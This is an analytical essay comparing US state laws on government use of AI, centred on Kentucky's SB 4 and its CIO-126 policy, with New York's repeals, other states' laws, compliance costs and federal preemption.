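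The same thing happened a year later. In December 2025 Hochul signed S7599, which extended disclosure rules to bodies ranging from law enforcement to local school districts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). The bill brought back impact assessments, at least every two years, with tests for accuracy as well as bias. An accuracy test might have caught the mistaken eviction. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* shows that an agency would have had to stop using any tool found discriminatory or biased in an assessment.

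The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2026), a bill to repeal those assessments, followed on January 8, and Hochul signed it on February 13, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Local governments, school districts and public universities now only have to list their employment tools, and only "to the extent feasible". Public.Law's copy of the code still included the repealed assessments two weeks after the signing, so readers can mistake them for current law.

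### The laws side by side

The table shows the laws as they stood in December 2026, except that Connecticut's column describes the 2023 act as first passed.

| | Kentucky | Connecticut | Maryland | New Hampshire | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | State agencies | State agencies and courts | Executive branch, with exemptions; public universities, except research and academic uses | All three branches of state government | State agencies; local bodies and public universities for employment tools and job protections |
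| Registry | Generative and high-risk systems; goes to legislators | All AI systems; published | High-risk systems; combined list published | Yearly report on agencies' systems; published | Systems that affect the public; employment tools listed online |
| Assessment before use | Documented review; risk management program for high-risk systems | Impact assessment | Compliance with state policies; impact assessment can come later | No impact assessment | None since the repeals |
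| Notice to the public | Disclaimer for most uses; explanation of AI's role in decisions | None to individuals | To people found to have been harmed | For unreviewed AI content and interactions with AI | None to individuals |
| Human review or appeal | Review varies with risk; appeal of consequential decisions | Neither | Neither; advice on opting out after harm | Review before irreversible decisions | Neither since the repeals |
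| Outright bans | None | Systems that the agency head finds discriminatory | New systems that break state policies | Three prohibited uses | Replacing public employees with AI |
| Consequence of a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Removal of prohibited systems; no fine | No fine |

SB 4 is the only one of the five laws that guarantees an appeal, and it has the broadest disclaimer rule. It tells the public less about the government's AI systems as a whole, since the other four states all publish at least some of that information. Enforcement is weak in all five states because none of the laws imposes fines. They rely on officials to police other officials, though a published registry lets journalists and advocates help.

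### Montana, Texas and Virginia

Montana and Texas passed laws in the same year as Kentucky, and both laws also apply to local government. Montana's HB 178, which is closer to New Hampshire's law, restricts how state and local bodies may use AI and requires them to disclose certain uses and have a person review certain decisions. Texas's SB 1964 is closer to SB 4. Under it, the state's Department of Information Resources writes a code of ethics and minimum standards, with the strictest rules for systems that make consequential decisions or are a controlling factor in them. The Texas law took effect on September 1, 2025, and Montana's a month later, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*.

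Covering local government matters because cities, counties and school districts make many of the decisions that affect people most directly. For example, a Kentuckian who applies to a city housing authority gets none of SB 4's protections.

Most of the 2026 laws on WashU Law's list are narrower. Idaho, Utah and Virginia passed laws about schools, while Indiana's SB 256 amended its code on state offices and administration.

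In 2025, Virginia legislators considered House Bill 2046 and Senate Bill 1214, both on the "development, deployment, and use by public bodies" of high-risk AI. LegiPlex's *Kentucky Senate Bill SB4* (2025) lists them among the bills most similar to SB 4. Neither appears to have become law, since WashU Law lists only two Virginia statutes on government use, one on AI tools in criminal procedure and the 2026 one on teaching. Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, so Virginia also ended up without a general AI law for companies.

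### Why these states began with government

Cormen told a New Hampshire House committee that the bill restricted only state agencies. "I want to protect everyone's rights," Cormen said, according to Rayno. Government is the obvious concern for several of the prohibited uses, such as mass surveillance, where the state can arrest people based on what it sees.

In Connecticut, the argument was more about competence. Mahdavi and Ferguson wrote in *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI* that agencies may not understand the AI tools they use, and that such tools have often produced biased or inaccurate results. This is a good reason to require an assessment before an agency buys an AI tool. But it applies just as well to a small landlord or employer, so it does not explain why a state would regulate only its own agencies.

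Supporters of New York's LOADinG Act cared at least as much about state employees. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a sponsor, said the act would give the state "clear processes and standards" for new systems, Silicon UK reported. The state's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, wanted to protect workers' jobs, rights and privacy. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) later supported extending the law to more public bodies, arguing that governments often used AI to decide eligibility for benefits without oversight or the public's knowledge. The job protections are the part that survived both repeals. A state can guarantee these protections to its own employees far more easily than it can require private firms to provide them.

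The preamble to Maryland's act calls for a "principled yet adaptable, pragmatic path forward" and says the state must make its own use of AI trustworthy. It also says people should get clear explanations of outcomes and, where appropriate, a human alternative, but the act itself guarantees neither.

Unlike Bledsoe's argument, none of these depends on Congress regulating companies. Connecticut's 2023 act even prepared for the state to regulate them itself. It created a working group of legislators' appointees, industry representatives and academics to recommend rules for private-sector AI in a report due by February 2024. In 2024, Maroney, the Senate chair of the committee where the 2023 act began, brought forward the private-sector bill that Lamont threatened to veto.

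## Where the approaches part, and how trackers and commentators judge them

Byte Back AI's *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI*, an early assessment, described SB 4 as "perhaps the nation's most far-reaching law" on a state's own use of AI. It traced the bill's concepts to Colorado's first AI law and to Vermont's and Connecticut's laws on government use. The description is fair for SB 4's provisions on notice and appeals, but Connecticut's law remains stricter on discrimination. The description would also have been harder to defend six weeks earlier, when New York's LOADinG Act still required human review of benefits decisions.

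Byte Back AI also found it notable that Republicans led the bill in a year when their party was pushing to deregulate AI. This looks less unusual when compared with other states. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills in 42 states for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data and technology policy. Democrats introduced more than 75% of the bills, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that became law. The Republican bills often dealt with government use or with protecting companies from liability.

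About 9% of the 210 bills, or roughly 19, became law. Gluck and colleagues found that most of these concerned government use or state investment, but that finding needs some caution because the same report counts eleven signed laws that directly affect private companies, which leaves less than half for government use and investment. It is clearer that no state passed a new free-standing law for companies on high-risk AI in 2025. Only five of the bills on high-risk AI or automated decisions got beyond one chamber.

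Some summaries of SB 4 are unreliable. Ungovr says the law mandates human review of consequential outcomes, but the codified text, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, lets the amount of review vary with the use and its risk. Akin Gump's *Kentucky Passes Bill to Regulate AI in Government* describes a duty on "any governmental body" to disclose generative AI, but the duty also covers other kinds of AI and does not extend to cities and counties.

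Published criticism of the agency rules seems scarce. Senator Williams objected to the election sections, and law firms have mostly described the rest without judging it. But one general criticism of state governments applies to SB 4. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many state leaders start planning how to use AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate at all. The enacted law lacks the first draft's test of whether AI was the best solution. It also requires every agency to report potential uses for generative and high-risk AI, with their benefits and risks, which gives agencies a reason to find uses.

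### Whether a government-only law protects people where it matters

Kentucky's other laws do little to cover the private-sector decisions that SB 4 leaves out. The state has no law requiring bias audits or impact assessments for AI hiring tools, according to Recording Law's *Kentucky AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. Job applicants must rely on the Kentucky Civil Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law.

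The attorney general's case against Character.AI shows both the strength and the limits of more general laws. According to Recording Law, the complaint alleges that the company's chatbots exposed children to sexual content and promoted self-harm, and that the company collected children's data without parental consent. Parents can find harmful chatbot conversations on a child's phone, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system may see only a form letter, which makes any harm harder to detect.

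Supporters of regulating government use of AI first have a good argument about timing. SB 4 has applied since March 2025, but until January 1, 2027, Colorado's AI law gives a rental applicant in Denver no more rights than SB 4 gives one in Louisville.

Legislators may also find it easier to agree on limits for government than for industry. Gluck and colleagues point out that Republican-led Texas and Montana banned certain AI practices in laws on government use while critics were accusing broad industry rules of copying the European Union. This helps explain why public-sector laws pass, but it isn't evidence that public decisions do more harm than private ones.

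The two approaches also share a weakness, because both now depend heavily on notices. Gluck and colleagues compare the trend to privacy law, where advocates have long complained that notices leave consumers to protect themselves. Supporters reply that notices help people use rights they already have. SB 4's disclaimer is more useful than a notice alone because people can also appeal, at least for consequential decisions.

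### Whether agencies keep duties that carry no penalty

In October 2024, Kentucky had neither an inventory of its AI systems nor a common AI policy, according to the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee's *Executive Branch Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024). Within a year, the Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT) had formed the governance committee and issued a detailed policy, *CIO-126* (2025), which took effect on October 6, 2025. It covers executive branch agencies and any other public body that uses COT's infrastructure or services.

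The CIO-126 policy is much stricter than SB 4. SB 4 allows an agency to use high-risk AI systems if it has a risk management program, but under the policy agencies "may not use" them at all. The policy also requires human review of every consequential decision, so a person must now review the refusal of the benefits applicant with someone else's eviction on file before it becomes final, though the policy does not require a person to hear the appeal.

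The ban's scope is uncertain because the policy also allows AI to produce "an input to an overall process". An agency can't use a scoring tool if the score is a substantial factor in refusing benefits, since that makes the tool a high-risk AI system, but it can use the tool if the score is only an input and a person reviews the decision. Neither SB 4 nor the policy defines "substantial factor", so an agency that wants to keep its scoring tool has an incentive to call the score an input. The policy also explains how to document bias when AI contributes to a consequential decision, which suggests that COT expected some of these uses to continue.

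The policy's data rules are also hard to reconcile. One clause bars employees from entering any nonpublic material into generative AI, which would stop a caseworker from using it to summarize an applicant's file. Another waives the need for a person's consent if the state collected the data under a statute or regulation. The policy also copies SB 4's definition of an AI system word for word, including the exclusion that breaks off mid-sentence.

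CIO-126 provides some of the enforcement that SB 4 lacks. Employees who break the policy can be disciplined or dismissed, and COT can charge an agency for fixing a violation. But each agency enforces the policy on its own staff and can ask COT for an exception. COT can also lift the ban on high-risk systems without a legislative vote. SB 4 requires COT to update its policies at least once a year, so the ban may already have changed.

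It is less clear whether COT met its two statutory deadlines. It had to issue administrative regulations and send legislators its first annual report by December 1, 2025. Neither the regulations nor any annual report appears to be publicly available.

COT may still have met the deadline for the report, which does not have to be public. The apparent absence of regulations is more worrying. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission publishes the state's regulations (*General Assembly Action*, 2026), so a finished one should be easy to find. Unlike an internal policy, a regulation would also have the force of law and give the public a chance to comment.

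The evidence on voluntary compliance is mixed. COT did the work it could do internally, and it went further than the legislature asked on the central rule. Outsiders cannot check whether agencies follow the policy, because they cannot see which systems agencies use or which applications COT rejected. A fine alone would not fix this, but publishing the registry would help.

Capacity may also be a problem. A November 2026 report by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, found that many new AI leadership roles in state government lack staff, funding and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). The current statutes of the Kentucky General Assembly still make COT responsible for AI policy, but they now also give it the functions of the Kentucky Communications Network Authority, the agency responsible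 for the state's KentuckyWired broadband network.

### What compliance costs

These costs can be hard to predict. Colorado's legislative analysts had expected the first law to have little effect on state agencies, but by August 2025 the state estimated that its own compliance would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. That estimate covers the state's own use of AI and excludes anything companies would have had to spend. It is therefore at least as much evidence that public-sector rules can be expensive as it is an argument against regulating business.

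Kentucky could face the same surprise, because agencies do not always know which of their products contain AI. State education officials told the 2025 AI Task Force that they had trouble listing the AI products in Kentucky schools because the AI often runs behind the scenes (Bledsoe and Bray, 2025, *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). CIO-126 is meant to address this for state agencies by requiring vendors to disclose every use of generative AI in their bids and contracts. That will help more with new purchases than with software an agency bought years ago.

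Colorado's figure is still a poor guide to the cost of SB 4, which does not require the yearly impact assessments in Colorado's first law. Kentucky agencies should also save on risk management programs for as long as COT bans such systems. But CIO-126 requires a person to check generative AI output for accuracy before anyone acts on it, which takes staff time and could cancel much of what the software saves. The ban also does harm that won't appear in a budget if it keeps an agency from using a tool that would have got benefits to people faster.

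For companies, the dispute is partly about who can afford to comply. The National Retail Federation, the largest US retail trade association, told the task force it was concerned about compliance costs, barriers to AI startups and reduced competition. It favored voluntary standards and a clearer split of responsibility between developers and deployers. Colorado's replacement law addresses some of these concerns and should cost less to follow, although human review could be expensive for a company with many applicants.

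### Whether states should regulate companies

Kate Shanks, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce's senior vice president of public affairs, warned the Artificial Intelligence Task Force on June 26, 2025, that a patchwork of state AI laws could raise the cost of doing business for Kentucky employers, according to the task force's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting of the 2025 Interim* (2025). That burden was still mostly prospective, since she also told legislators that most of the laws states had passed only set up task forces.

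An employer that hires across state lines will soon face a ban on intentional discrimination by AI in Texas, a duty to give notices and explanations in Colorado, and no AI-specific hiring rules in Kentucky. The employer could simplify compliance by following Colorado's rules everywhere. That would help applicants in Kentucky, but it would also let Colorado's legislature set terms for people who cannot vote in Colorado.

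Advocates also raised free speech as a reason for caution before Kentucky's Information Technology Oversight Committee on January 12, 2026. The hearing included a tense debate over whether and how to regulate AI, according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky lawmakers clash over KentuckyWired upgrade timeline, hear free-speech warning on AI*. xAI has made a similar argument against Colorado in court.

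States that regulate companies reply that Congress has left them no alternative. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, September 2026) reported that members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly. Even a federal law might not replace state laws. Safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced models, for instance, would not cover what a landlord must disclose to a rejected tenant.

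### Federal preemption

The patchwork argument has had its greatest influence in Washington. In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a spending bill that could have imposed a moratorium on state AI laws or withheld money from states that went too far. Kentucky officials did not know whether SB 4 would be affected. Jim Barnhart, COT's chief information officer, said it was "premature to try to determine any impacts", the Lexington public radio station WUKY (2025) reported. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

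President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directed White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not those on states' own purchasing and use of AI. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026.

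SB 4's agency rules are therefore safer than Colorado's law, though the order does not guarantee their survival. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the exemption limits only what the advisers may propose, so Congress could still write a broader law. It would then have to justify federal control over how Kentucky's agencies manage their own software, which would raise difficult questions about state sovereignty. The dormant Commerce Clause, one of xAI's grounds for challenging Colorado's law, is also a weaker basis for challenging these rules because it generally leaves a state free to choose what it buys.

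The election sections of SB 4 are less protected. They regulate messages that private groups pay for, so an exemption for government use of AI would not cover them.

### Bledsoe and the 2026 session

Bledsoe and Bray's November 2025 report, the task force's second set of recommendations, mostly kept to the approach behind SB 4. It urged Kentucky's members of Congress to work on national policies on consumer protection, retailers' use of personal data, data-driven pricing, and the costs to small businesses of a patchwork of state laws. Bray said some of the group's ideas were better suited to the federal level (Horsley, 2025, *Protecting kids, planning for data centers among AI issues KY legislature urged*).

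But the report also recommended that state legislators consider strengthening the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which applies to private companies. This was a modest step away from leaving regulation of the private sector to Congress. The recommendation may not reflect Bledsoe's own view, because the co-chairs described the recommendations as restatements of testimony. The report also recommended considering changes to the AI policy for state agencies, which was then five weeks old, but gave no indication of whether the policy was too strict or too loose.

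Bledsoe seems more willing to have the state act on likeness rights. In October 2025 she told the task force that the right to control the commercial use of one's likeness comes from state law, and encouraged members to study a 2025 bill on the subject before the next session. The final report still listed likeness rights among the matters for Congress.

The 2026 session produced no law comparable to Colorado's or Texas's. House Bill 455 would have restricted AI in psychotherapy. It passed the House 88 to 7 on February 23, but went no further than a Senate committee, according to FastDemocracy's *AN ACT relating to artificial intelligence and declaring an emergency* (2026). Three other bills, which the Kentucky General Assembly's *Index Heading* (2026) lists under technology, also failed:

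- House Bill 227, on addictive features and age checks, which as introduced covered AI companion platforms as well as social media;
- House Bill 318, on property rights in a person's name, voice and likeness;
- House Bill 33, which would have banned surveillance pricing, the practice of using personal data to set what each customer pays.

One privacy measure from the same list, House Bill 692, did become law. It concerns the data that smart televisions collect by recognizing what people watch. It adds to private companies' duties but has little to do with decisions about jobs or housing.

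A failed chatbot bill suggests how SB 4 could shape later rules for companies. The Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to mental health chatbots* (2026) took its definitions of AI and AI system from SB 4, including the unfinished exclusion. Had it passed, the exclusion would have become part of a law binding private developers, who would have had more reason than a state agency to test what the missing words meant.

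Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Lexington Democrat, is introducing another bill, which would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can escape criminal liability by blaming it, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The bill would not help someone who lost an apartment because a screening tool confused two people with similar names.
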